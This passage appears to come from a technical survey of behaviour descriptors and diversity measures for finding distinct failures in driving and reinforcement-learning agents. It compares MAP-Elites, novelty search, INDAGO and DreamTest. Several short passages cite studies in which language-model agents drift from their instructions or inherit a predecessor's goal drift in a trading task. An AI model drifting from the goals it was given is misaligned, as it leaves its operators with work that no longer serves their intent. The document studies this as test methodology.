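All four runs have the same mean distance from the lane center, 0.4, so this measure can't separate them. *DeepHyperion* (2021), which describes a MAP-Elites-style tool for testing self-driving cars, includes this mean over the whole road among its features. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) instead measures driving quality by the largest distance. The largest distances are 2, 2, 0.8 and 0.4, so only A and B still have the same value.

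Five of the eight summaries in the table also give the same result for runs A and B. The final state and the two samples miss both excursions, while visit counts and the share of time over the limit don't record when the excursions happen. The time to recover is two steps in both runs because it measures how long the excursion lasts. To tell whether the recovery came late, a tester has to record the step at which the vehicle returned, which is 4 in run A and 10 in run B.

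Adding more numbers doesn't necessarily help. *A Two-Level Stochastic Model for the Lateral Movement of Vehicles* (2024) compares real and simulated ten-second recordings of cars within their lanes using ten numbers: the maximum, minimum, range, mean, median, two quartiles and standard deviation of the position, plus the mean and standard deviation of its changes from one moment to the next. Runs A and B have the same value for all ten. The numbers suit their original purpose of checking whether simulated cars sway as much as real ones, but none of them depends on when a sway happens. Other measures are easy to find. *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, 2021) collects 126 measures from the literature on driving quality.

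### What limits hide

The share of time over the limit, the first crossing and the time to recover do not distinguish C from D, since neither run crosses the limit. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu et al., 2026) describes a driving benchmark in which a car fails lane keeping only if it stays more than half a meter from the centerline for two seconds in a row, not counting intersections. A single step back within half a meter resets the count, so a car could repeatedly swing out for 1.9 seconds and still pass. If a run failed only after three steps in a row over the limit, all four runs would pass too.

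Zhu and colleagues also found large differences among plans with equal scores. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, two or more of a planner's 800 candidate plans tied for the best overall score, and on average about 147 tied. Within these groups, the planned direction wavered by anywhere from about 0.4 to 7.3 radians. The plans tied partly because the score includes a pass-or-fail comfort check, which hardly any plan failed. Replacing the check with a graded margin would separate some of these plans, just as recording the distance itself separates C from D.

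Graded scores can also hide differences, as the "always" and "eventually" scores showed. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) discusses scores for how far a signal can shift in time without breaking its specification. In its example, two signals share the same early violation, but only one later completes a second subtask. Both get the same score because the early violation outweighs everything after it. With such a score, an early excursion could hide a late one in the same run.

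### Trends and half-run averages

The fitted trend is steeper for B, the late recovery, than for C, the slow drift. A straight-line fit gives the most influence to steps far from the middle of the run, so two large values near the end tilt the line upward. A tester who looked for drift by choosing the run with the steepest trend would pick B from the four runs.

This reversal depends on the excursion taking up a fifth of the run. In a run of 1,000 steps, an excursion to 2 that lasts 20 steps and ends ten steps before the finish makes the fitted line rise by only about 0.23 from start to finish, compared with 0.8 for a drift from 0 to 0.8. But excursions may not always be short, so it is safer to also record how much the distance varies. *A Time Series Forest for Classification and Feature Extraction* (2013) uses the mean, the standard deviation and the slope over chosen intervals. Over each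 full example run, the standard deviation is 0.8 for B and about 0.26 for C, so B varies much more than C as well as having a steeper trend. Together, the mean, standard deviation and slope separate all four runs.

Calculating them for every interval in a run of 500 steps would mean covering 125,250 intervals, or about 4,000 if lengths are limited to powers of two. The smaller number may be fine for a program that learns from labeled examples which intervals matter, but it is far too many for a grid, so a tester has to choose a few.

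Half-run averages are one such choice, and they separate all four runs with only two numbers. They are a two-window version of the time-window averages that Gomes and Christensen used for robot swarms. Still, it is easy to construct other runs that they merge:

- If the distance is 2 at steps 5 and 6 and 0 otherwise, the excursion is split between the halves. The averages are (0.4, 0.4), the same as for the steady offset. The trend is 0 in both runs as well.
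- If the distance is 0 for five steps and then 0.8 for five, the averages are (0, 0.8), the same as for the late recovery, although the vehicle never crosses the limit.
- If the distance rises evenly from 0 to 0.8 in each half, with a correction in between, the averages are again (0.4, 0.4). The vehicle drifts twice, but the summary shows no drift.

*An Improvement of PAA on Trend-Based Approximation for Time Series* (2019) explains that two stretches with opposite trends can have the same average, and that averaging over longer stretches loses more of the trend. Using more windows helps but makes the descriptor longer.

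### How close together the samples must be

Samples are certain to catch an event only if the spacing between them is no longer than the event. If samples are *s* steps apart and a shorter event of *L* steps is equally likely to start at any point, the chance of catching it is *L*/*s*. The samples at steps 5 and 10 therefore have a 40% chance of catching a two-step excursion, and they miss it in both A and B. Samples at steps 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 would catch every two-step excursion, but a run of 1,000 steps would need 500 samples for the same guarantee.

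Biologists who watch animals have to make a similar choice. *A simulated comparison of behavioural observation sampling methods* (Brereton, Tuke and Fernandez, 2022) simulates two ways of recording behavior. "Pinpoint" sampling records what the animal is doing at set moments, while "one-zero" sampling records whether a behavior occurred at any time during each interval.

One simulated behavior was brief and took up 0.5% of the time. Pinpoint samples every 500 seconds had an average error of 0.2 percentage points, but the middle 95% of errors ran from −0.5 points, when the samples missed the behavior completely, to +12 points. One-zero sampling at the same spacing overstated the time spent on the behavior by 68 points on average.

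Brereton and colleagues reasonably prefer pinpoint sampling for estimating how much time animals spend on something. A tester cares more about whether a rare event happened at all, and because each run gets its own descriptor, errors in one run don't cancel errors in another. Brereton and colleagues grant that one-zero sampling may still be better for behavior that is rare, short and important, such as courtship displays, and failures fit that description well.

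The equivalent for distances is to record the largest value in each part of the run. The half-run maxima are (2, 0) for A, (0, 2) for B, (0.36, 0.8) for C and (0.4, 0.4) for D. These maxima separate all four runs, and also separate D from the run with an excursion at steps 5 and 6, whose maxima are (2, 2). But they don't show how long an excursion lasted, and a single faulty sensor reading can change them.

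Another way to avoid missing events is to time the samples by what happens in the run. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses a language model to design descriptors for a robot with a gripper. The model first proposes four moments, which can be fixed times or events such as the gripper's first contact with an object. A sample taken when an event begins catches it however short it is. In the lane example, though, the position at the first crossing is 2 in both A and B, so the descriptor must also include the time of the crossing. Runs like C and D again need a separate entry to show that the event never happened.

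### Short events in long runs

Averages include every step, so they never miss an event completely, but they dilute it. If the distance rises by *h* for *L* steps in a run of *T* steps, the average rises by

$$\Delta = \frac{hL}{T}$$

In runs A and B, the excursion moves the average by 2 × 2/10, or 0.4. In a run of 1,000 steps, 20 steps at a distance of 2 move the average by only 0.04. If an archive divides distances from 0 to 2.4 into 50 intervals, each is 0.048 wide, so the excursion may leave the run in the same interval. Averaging each half of the run separately doubles the effect to 0.08. Averaging over ten 100-step windows raises it to 0.4 if the whole excursion falls within one window.

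Visit counts can lose short events. In a run of 1,000 steps, the 1% filter that Gomes and Christensen used removes every state with ten steps or fewer. Suppose the sensors pass through three states during the 20-step excursion, for seven, seven and six steps. The filter removes all three and leaves no trace of the excursion, which makes it a poor choice for a tester.

Agents built on language models have the same problem as the household agents because their runs vary so much in length. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collected 2,518 runs from three sets of tasks. Runs averaged 10 steps for biological data analysis and 33 for work in a computer terminal, and some lasted up to 200. One wrong action changes a run's average less when the run is longer, but it may well do more harm there because an early error can affect many later steps.

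A simple remedy is to average only around the failure. Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023) did this in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, a report on a contest between programs that design roads on which a simulated car leaves its lane. They counted distinct failures with a grid of four features, each divided into ten intervals. Because only a short part of a long road causes a failure, they computed the features from 30 meters before the failure to 30 meters after it. If a car is 2 meters off center for 20 meters and centered otherwise, its average distance from the center is 0.07 meters over a 600-meter road but 0.67 meters over the 60-meter window.

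The window has drawbacks too. It leaves out when the failure happened, so averaging from one step before the excursion to one step after it gives the same result for A and B. It can also cut off the start of a drift. The two driving agents in the contest had speed limits of 70 and 25 kilometers per hour, at which a car covers 30 meters in about 1.5 and 4.3 seconds. If the car had been drifting for 20 seconds before it left the lane, the features would describe only the end of the drift. A run like C also has no failure to center the window on.

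Averaging over many steps helps detect slow drift when measurements are noisy. Suppose each reading has a random error of about 0.5 and the vehicle is 0.1 off center. No single reading would reveal this, but the average of 400 independent readings has an error of only about 0.025. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, explains that in factory inspection, ordinary charts quickly show large shifts in a process, while small shifts call for charts that combine measurements over time. A summary meant to detect both kinds of failure therefore needs a long average for drift and a measure such as the maximum, which doesn't dilute short excursions.

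### When the record ends too soon

If run C kept rising at the same rate, it would cross the limit at step 13, three steps after the record ends. "No crossing" means only that the vehicle hadn't crossed by the last recorded step, so this label can miss a drift when a run stops early.

Statisticians call such a record right-censored. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, apply the idea to language models with a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, the agent can take a small reward or keep waiting for a larger one at the end. Agents took the small reward in 14,025 of 84,540 runs. Bogdanov and colleagues treat each of the other valid runs as evidence that the agent waited at least 20 steps, without assuming it would have waited forever.

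Early and late failures also came with different explanations. Of the agents that gave in during the first six steps, 42.6% cited impulse or craving. In the last six, 16.0% did, while 19.7% cited fatigue. The models wrote these explanations themselves, so they don't establish what caused the failures, and the eight models date from 2024 and 2025. Still, a success rate alone would combine failures that a tester might want to examine separately.

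Extending the trend of a short record can't reliably predict a crossing, because drift can level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that language models' drift from their instructions did so in long conversations. For run C, dividing the remaining margin of 0.2 by the slope of 0.089 predicts a crossing in a little over two steps, but a vehicle that levels off at 0.9 can have the same first ten steps as one that leaves the lane. A clearly smaller slope in the second half than in the first suggests leveling off, but the only sure way to find out is to run the scenario for longer.

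When a record ends before the system is back in range, Chen and colleagues use the time left in the record as the recovery time and set the time back in range to zero. If run B's record stopped after step 9, its recovery time would be two steps, the same as in the full run, even though the vehicle was still out of range. If the record stopped after step 8, the recovery time would be one step, so a shorter record would make the recovery look faster. The zero for time back in range shows that something is wrong, so both numbers are worth keeping.

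Chen and colleagues extend records that are too short by repeating the last value, and they warn that this can overestimate how well a system recovers or stays in range. Repeating the last value of run C would turn the drift into a steady offset of 0.8 that never crosses the limit.

A record can also start too late to show drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave language-model agents in a simulated stock-trading task a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted from its goal. The agents often continued the drift. If a tester recorded only the later agent's steps, that agent's distance from the goal might look constant, as in run D, because the drift happened before the record began.

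### Testing a summary with pairs of runs

Since every summary merges some runs, a tester can check a proposed one before spending a search budget on it.

1. List pairs of runs that must stay apart, such as an early and a late excursion. Invent the runs if no recordings exist, and make them as long as the real ones.
2. List pairs that should count as the same, such as two runs that differ by a delay of one step.
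3. Compute the descriptors of both runs in each pair and find the gap in each number.
4. Divide each gap by the width of a cell. A pair is certain to land in different cells only if at least one gap is as wide as a cell or wider.
5. If a pair that must stay apart fails, change the features or narrow the cells, and test all the pairs again.

The table shows the larger of the two gaps for some of the runs above.

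| Pair that must stay apart | Half-run averages | Half-run maxima |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 2 |
| B and C | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| C and D | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| Excursion at steps 5 and 6, and D | 0 | 1.6 |

With cells 0.2 wide, the maxima separate every pair. The averages don't separate the last pair, however narrow the cells are, and they are unreliable for B and C. If cells start at 0, B and C land in different cells only because 0.8 lies exactly on a boundary. If the late excursion reached 1.99 instead of 2, the second average would be 0.796 and B and C would share a cell.

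Both descriptors do badly on the delayed pair. Moving the excursion from steps 5 and 6 to steps 6 and 7 changes the averages by 0.4 and one of the maxima by 2, so a one-step delay looks like a new kind of failure. Recording the largest distance and the step at which it first occurs would work better. If the cells for time are three steps wide, A and B still always fall in different cells, while runs that differ by one step usually share a cell. But in a nearly constant run like D, tiny random changes would determine which step has the largest distance. A tester could prevent this by recording the step only when the distance exceeds the limit and entering 0 otherwise.

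The cell widths to use are those of the final archive, because *DeepHyperion* can rescale its map after a search so that a fixed number of cells covers the range from the smallest to the largest value found. With ten cells and half-run averages between 0 and 1, each cell is 0.1 wide, and B and C are certain to fall in different cells. One extreme run with an average of 4 would widen the cells to 0.4, and B and C could then share a cell.

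Some failures look the same in every summary because the record lacks the information needed to tell them apart. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift in agents built on language models. In one, the goal has disappeared from the text the agent is working with. In the other, the goal and the object it concerns are both still there, but the agent no longer connects them. The two need different repairs, but if the record contains only the agent's distance from its goal, both can produce the same rising line as run C. To separate them, the tester would have to record something else, such as whether the goal still appears in the agent's text at each step.

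## Whether these summaries find distinct failures in trained agents

Comparing pairs of invented runs shows which failures a descriptor can separate, but not whether a search using it will find those failures in a real agent. Mazouni and colleagues ran the first test of this in 2024, using novelty search and MAP-Elites to look for varied failures in three trained policies. Later studies have counted distinct failures in other ways, and the ranking of methods can change with the count used.

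### Three agents and four ways to search

Mazouni and colleagues compared the two searches with random testing and with MDPFuzz, an existing tool that alters earlier scenarios and keeps those that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. They gave each method 5,000 tests per task, repeated everything with 10 random seeds, and reported medians. Every descriptor had two numbers, and they divided the range of possible values into a 50-by-50 grid.

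| Task | What the scenario sets | What counts as a failure | Descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | the initial force on the spacecraft | crashing or leaving the screen | horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground |
| Bipedal Walker | 15 stretches of ground, each flat or with a pit, steps or a stump | the robot's body hits the ground | position relative to the goal and body angle, both averaged over the run |
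| Taxi | where the taxi and the passenger start, and the destination | hitting a wall or taking an illegal action, such as dropping off a passenger who isn't aboard | number of actions until pickup, and from pickup to drop-off |

The next table compares the number of failing scenarios each method found with the number random testing found. The gains for Lunar Lander and Taxi are the largest reported.

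| Method | Bipedal Walker | Lunar Lander | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 30% more | 206% more | 12% more |
| Novelty search | 56% more | 152% more | 23% fewer |
| MDPFuzz | 17% more | about the same | 27% fewer |

Only MAP-Elites beat random testing in all three tasks. Novelty search also varied a lot from seed to seed, and Mazouni and colleagues don't recommend it as a general method. One possible reason for its poor result in Taxi is that the descriptor counts a longer drive to the passenger as new behavior whether or not the taxi makes a mistake. Novelty search could therefore use up its tests on long trips without mistakes. MAP-Elites is less prone to this because it keeps the scenario with the lowest reward in each cell.

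These figures are counts of scenarios, so two nearly identical starts that lead to the same crash count twice. To measure variety, Mazouni and colleagues counted the cells that held at least one failure. By this count, the two searches did significantly better than random testing in only one of the three tasks, Lunar Lander, where MAP-Elites filled up to 189% more cells and novelty search 138% more. In Bipedal Walker, novelty search found 56% more failures without filling significantly more cells, so the extra failures were mostly similar to others, as measured by the descriptor.

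### Varied landings and similar crashes

MAP-Elites has an advantage when the score is the number of filled cells, because it is designed to fill them. Mazouni and colleagues therefore added a measure that doesn't depend on the descriptor. For each failed run, they averaged the distances from its final state to the three nearest final states of other failures. In Lunar Lander, the failures from the two searches were up to 30% less spread out than those from random testing, even though the same runs showed nearly three times as many kinds of failure by the number of filled cells.

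One measure describes the first contact with the ground, and the other describes the end of the run. That fits Mazouni and colleagues' view that varied landings led to crashes at the same edge of the landscape. MDPFuzz showed the opposite pattern. Its crashes were about 10% more spread out than those from random testing, but the landings before them were more alike.

There is another possible reason for the 30% drop, which is that MAP-Elites simply found more failures. When more points share the same space, each has closer neighbors. For *n* points spread evenly over a space with *d* dimensions, the typical distance to a neighbor shrinks in proportion to

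$$n^{-1/d}$$

The failures MAP-Elites found may not have been any more alike than those from random testing, because it found about three times as many, and more points in the same space lie closer together. Tripling the number of points shortens the distances between neighbors by 42% in two dimensions and 31% in three. The final state in Lunar Lander has eight numbers, for which the drop would be only 13%, but crashes probably vary in just a few of them. Comparing equally large random samples of failures from each method would settle this.

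The count of cells has the opposite bias, since more failures tend to fill more cells. MAP-Elites found 206% more failures than random testing and filled 189% more cells, so it filled nearly as many cells per failure. Nearly matching that rate with so many more failures is a good result, because later failures increasingly land in cells that earlier ones have filled.

In Taxi, the number of failures explains less of why the final states were farther apart. MDPFuzz found 27% fewer failures, and their final states were up to 50% farther apart. On a flat map, 27% fewer points would be only about 17% farther apart. The final states of all its runs, passing and failing, were also about 40% farther apart on average, even though every method ran the same number of tests. MDPFuzz therefore seems to have reached more varied endings in Taxi, although it found the fewest failures.

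### Four descriptors for the same walker

Mazouni and colleagues also repeated the Bipedal Walker experiment with three other pairs of numbers. They took all four pairs from earlier work on the same robot. That work offered features such as the force on the joints, how often both legs are off the ground, and the angle and speed of the hips. All of these are averages over the run.

Novelty search found 90% more failures than random testing with its best pair and about 20% fewer with its worst. MAP-Elites varied much less, finding between 11.5% and 30% more than random testing. Mazouni and colleagues attribute this to its use of reward, which keeps it searching near bad runs even when the descriptor guides it poorly. MAP-Elites is therefore the safer choice for a tester who isn't sure of a descriptor.

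The choice of descriptor pair hardly affected variety. Neither search filled significantly more cells with failures than random testing did, whichever of the four pairs it used. The experiment can't show that descriptors are unimportant for variety, though, because none of the four pairs records how or when the robot fell.

### Counting groups of similar runs

A grid needs someone to choose the descriptor before the search. Another way to count kinds of failure is to collect the failed runs first and let a program sort them into groups. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, set out the rule that several later studies have followed. Their tool, INDAGO, learns from an agent's training log to predict which scenarios will make it fail, searches for scenarios with a high predicted risk, and then runs the agent in them. They count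 the kinds of failure as follows:

1. Record a few measurements at every step of each failed run, such as a car's position or a walking robot's height.
2. Add zeros to the end of the shorter runs until all have the same length.
3. Sort the runs from all the methods under comparison into *k* groups with k-means, which places each run in the group whose average run is closest.
4. Choose *k* with the silhouette score, which is high when runs are much closer to their own group than to the next one. Accept a larger *k* only if it improves the score by at least 20%.
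5. Count how many groups contain at least one failure from each method.

They also measure how evenly a method's failures are spread over the groups. If a share *pᵢ* of them is in group *i*, the normalized entropy is

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is 0% if all the failures are in one group and 100% if every group has the same number. Biagiola and Tonella calculated it twice, once for groups of runs and once for groups of scenarios.

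Entropy can rank two test generators in opposite orders depending on whether it is computed over the scenarios or the runs. In a driving task where each scenario is a road, one version of INDAGO found 42 failures on average, with an entropy of 97.6% for roads but only 12.7% for runs. For comparison, 42 failures split 41 to 1 between two groups have an entropy of 16%. Another version found only 11 failures, with 83.8% for roads and 86.7% for runs. Someone who looked only at the roads would pick the first version, although nearly all of its failures were of one kind.

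Bartlett and colleagues used the same approach in 2025 to evaluate INDAGO-Nexus, which searches for scenarios that are risky and unlike those already chosen. Before grouping the runs, they also applied principal component analysis, which replaces a long list of numbers with the few combinations that vary most. Each cell below gives two medians over 50 searches, first for INDAGO-Nexus and then for INDAGO.

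| Agent | Groups of failed runs | Entropy of scenarios | Entropy of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking car | 7 / 5 | 64% / 0% | 62% / 49% |
| Self-driving car | 5.5 / 3 | 57% / 62% | 72% / 34% |
| Walking robot | 1 / 1 | 0% / 29% | 0% / 0% |

In the parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than INDAGO (10 compared with 14.5), but they fell into more groups. INDAGO's parking scenarios typically all fell into one group, yet they led to about five groups of runs, the reverse of the driving result from 2023. For the self-driving car, INDAGO-Nexus found more varied runs than INDAGO, using slightly less varied roads.

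The gap for the self-driving car is less certain than "83% more unique failures" suggests. The median was 5.5 groups, but the interquartile range across the 50 searches was six. The walking robot results provide little evidence about variety either way, since a typical search found only one or two failures. In the parking task, 10 failures fell into 7 groups, so most groups held only one or two of a search's failures. Those groups could be seven kinds of failure or seven slightly different runs, depending on which differences between runs affect the grouping.

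### When a group is really a length

Adding zeros can make the length of a run matter more than anything that happened in it. Biagiola and Tonella's walking robot starts at a height of about 1.4, and a run ends when it sinks to 1 or after 300 steps. Consider three falls:

- Robot A walks at a height of 1.4 until step 80, then sinks evenly to 1 by step 100.
- Robot B falls in exactly the same way, but 100 steps later.
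- Robot C walks at 1.4 until step 99 and drops to 1 at step 100.

Runs A and B end in the same kind of fall, while A and C only fall at the same time. The table shows how far apart four methods place these runs. The last row is on a different scale because it uses the measure by Altmann and colleagues that averages each state's distance to the nearest state in the other run.

| Method | A and B: same fall, later | A and C: different fall, same time |
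|---|---|---|
| Add zeros | 13.7 | 1.0 |
| Repeat the last height | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Compare only the last 50 steps | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average distance to the nearest state | 0 | 0.01 |

Filling the missing steps with zeros makes the delay count almost 14 times as much as the type of fall, because for 100 steps the program compares a walking robot with one at height zero. K-means would sort such runs mainly by when they ended. Principal component analysis would not help, because it keeps whatever varies most, which here is the length of the run.

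The length of a run can help distinguish failures. A robot that falls within 20 steps may never have recovered from its starting pose, while one that falls after 200 steps was walking and then stumbled. The last two methods in the table would merge those failures if the falls looked alike. If timing should separate failures, it is better to record it as a separate number and choose how much weight to give it.

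When shorter runs are padded with zeros, the weight of timing depends on an arbitrary choice of origin. In the parking task, zero is a point in the car park. If one car crashes early and another circles until time runs out, the distance between the two runs depends on how far from that point the second car was driving. Moving the origin would change this distance, and possibly the groups, without changing either run. The choice of origin makes no difference for runs of equal length.

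In the driving task, the distance between runs depends heavily on what is recorded. Biagiola and Tonella recorded the car's position on the map, as did Bartlett and colleagues, so the longer a car lasts, the more of its positions the program compares with zeros. Position also depends on the road, so two cars that miss their first bend in the same way are far apart if one road bends left and the other right. Some of the measured variety in runs therefore comes from the roads. *DreamTest* uses the same simulator but records the car's distance from the center of the road. Zero then means perfect driving, so a car that has left the road appears to return to the center and stay there. The zeros add little distance between cars that drive well until they fail, but they also hide that one car stopped much earlier than the other.

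None of these studies reports how closely the groups follow run length, so it isn't clear how many of the reported kinds of failure differ only in timing. An easy check would be to try predicting each failure's group from the length of its run alone. If that works, the grouping has mostly sorted the runs by length.

### How many groups, and how many repeats

The number of groups can also change which method performs best. *DreamTest* describes a method that learns from the training log to predict how a run will unfold and runs only the riskiest scenarios in the simulator. Its evaluation kept the zeros but, to avoid favoring one method, repeated the grouping with every number of groups from 2 to 40.

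When each method picked the riskiest scenarios from a random pool, *DreamTest* covered the most groups at nearly every setting in the parking and walking tasks. In the driving task, several rivals covered more when there were few groups, and *DreamTest* led when there were many, so results for a single number of groups could have favored either side. The paper reports the full range, but still describes the groups as only a proxy for distinct faults.

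Some searches can also double-count failures in a simpler way, because they start from scenarios in which the agent failed during training and may return to them. In the driving task, one such search with *DreamTest* proposed 50 scenarios and found 36.8 failures on average, but 33 of these were exact repeats from the training log. The remaining 3.8 covered 1.1 groups. Picking from a random pool instead produced 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups.

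Leaving out repeated failures can close a gap between methods. In Bartlett and colleagues' parking results, INDAGO found more failures in total than INDAGO-Nexus. In the *DreamTest* comparison, INDAGO-Nexus found 5.7 new parking failures, and a genetic search with INDAGO's kind of predictor found 5.4. Repeats are a likely explanation for INDAGO's earlier lead, but this isn't proven, because the agents and training logs may differ between the two studies.

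### Measuring the spread of scenarios

In 2026, Lin and colleagues measured the diversity of test scenarios, not of the runs they produced. They generated 10,000 scenarios with each of six methods and calculated how widely these were spread, using an entropy estimate based on each scenario's distance to its tenth-nearest neighbor. The estimate counted passing and failing scenarios equally. MAP-Elites ranked fifth on three tasks and last on the fourth, below random testing on all four. The paper also reports the average number of tests each method needed to find its first failure.

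| Task | Spread: random testing | Spread: MAP-Elites | First failure: random testing | First failure: MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 0.21 | −4.35 | 492 tests | 1,617 tests |
| Lunar Lander | 0.02 | −1.14 | 533 tests | 567 tests |
| Mountain Car | 0.02 | −1.20 | 2,177 tests | 656 tests |
| Humanoid | 14.69 | −80.61 | 1,261 tests | 1,789 tests |

A difference of 1 on this scale means the scenarios take up about 2.7 times less space. In Cart Pole, the difference of 4.56 is roughly equivalent to squeezing evenly spread scenarios into a hundredth of the available range.

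We can learn very little about failures from this measure. The Cart Pole agent failed in only 226 of 100,000 random tests, so it would fail in about 23 of 10,000 random scenarios, and the other 9,977 would determine nearly all of the score. Lin and colleagues observe that MAP-Elites found many failures despite its low score. Once it finds a failure, it keeps altering that scenario, which brings the scenarios closer together.

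Their plots show a drawback of this habit. In Cart Pole, MAP-Elites missed a region of failures in which the cart starts near the left limit with almost no speed, and Lin and colleagues think that even many more tests would hardly help. A tester who wants to know *where* an agent fails has reason to care about the spread of scenarios. But that spread can't show whether the missed failures were of a new kind, since nobody compared those runs with the ones MAP-Elites had found.

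Lin and colleagues' own method, Prior Random Testing, scored highest. It places each new scenario in the emptiest part of the range, while favoring regions the tester expects to be difficult. It found first failures quickly, needing 63 tests in Cart Pole and 70 in Lunar Lander. Its lead in spread is less surprising, because it is built to spread out scenarios, much as MAP-Elites is built to fill cells.

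### Why the rankings don't add up to one

These studies used different measures, so their results don't support a single ranking, and Lin and colleagues have not refuted Mazouni and colleagues.

| Study | What it compares | Which tests count | Measure of variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazouni and colleagues | descriptors and final states | failures | filled cells, and distance to the nearest final states |
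| Bartlett and colleagues | whole runs with added zeros | failures | number of groups |
| *DreamTest* | whole runs with added zeros | failures that aren't in the training log | number of groups, for 2 to 40 groups |
| Lin and colleagues | scenarios | all tests | how widely the scenarios are spread |

MAP-Elites can be near the top of the first row and near the bottom of the last without contradiction. If small changes to one risky scenario lead to many different landings, a search that stays close to that scenario will fill many cells with similar scenarios. In the driving results, the order of two methods changed within a single study depending on whether it compared scenarios or runs, so differences in agents or budgets don't fully explain such reversals.

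A difference in what was measured may explain why the Lunar Lander results also seem to conflict. Mazouni and colleagues reported that MAP-Elites found about three times as many failures as random testing, while Lin and colleagues found that it needed slightly more tests than random testing to reach its first failure. MAP-Elites started with 1,000 random scenarios in the 2024 experiment, and Lin and colleagues took their Lunar Lander settings from that experiment's code. If they kept the random phase, about 80% of searches would meet their first failure during it, given their agent's failure rate of 164 in 100,000. The time to a first failure would then depend very little on the descriptor, which has no influence until the random phase ends, whereas the total after 5,000 tests does depend on it.

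All of these measures are proxies for the number of separate faults an engineer needs to repair. Biagiola and Tonella came closest to testing this when they continued training their agents on the failures they had found. The agents learned to handle all of them, so the scenarios weren't impossible. But the researchers trained on each method's failures together, so the result doesn't show which failures shared a cause.

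Training on one group at a time would be more informative. If training on early falls also fixes the late ones, the two groups probably come from one fault, which the summary has counted twice. If training on one group fixes only half of its failures, the summary has probably merged two faults. Retraining can also change how a network behaves in unrelated situations, so a tester would need to repeat the training several times and compare it with the same amount of extra training on ordinary scenarios.
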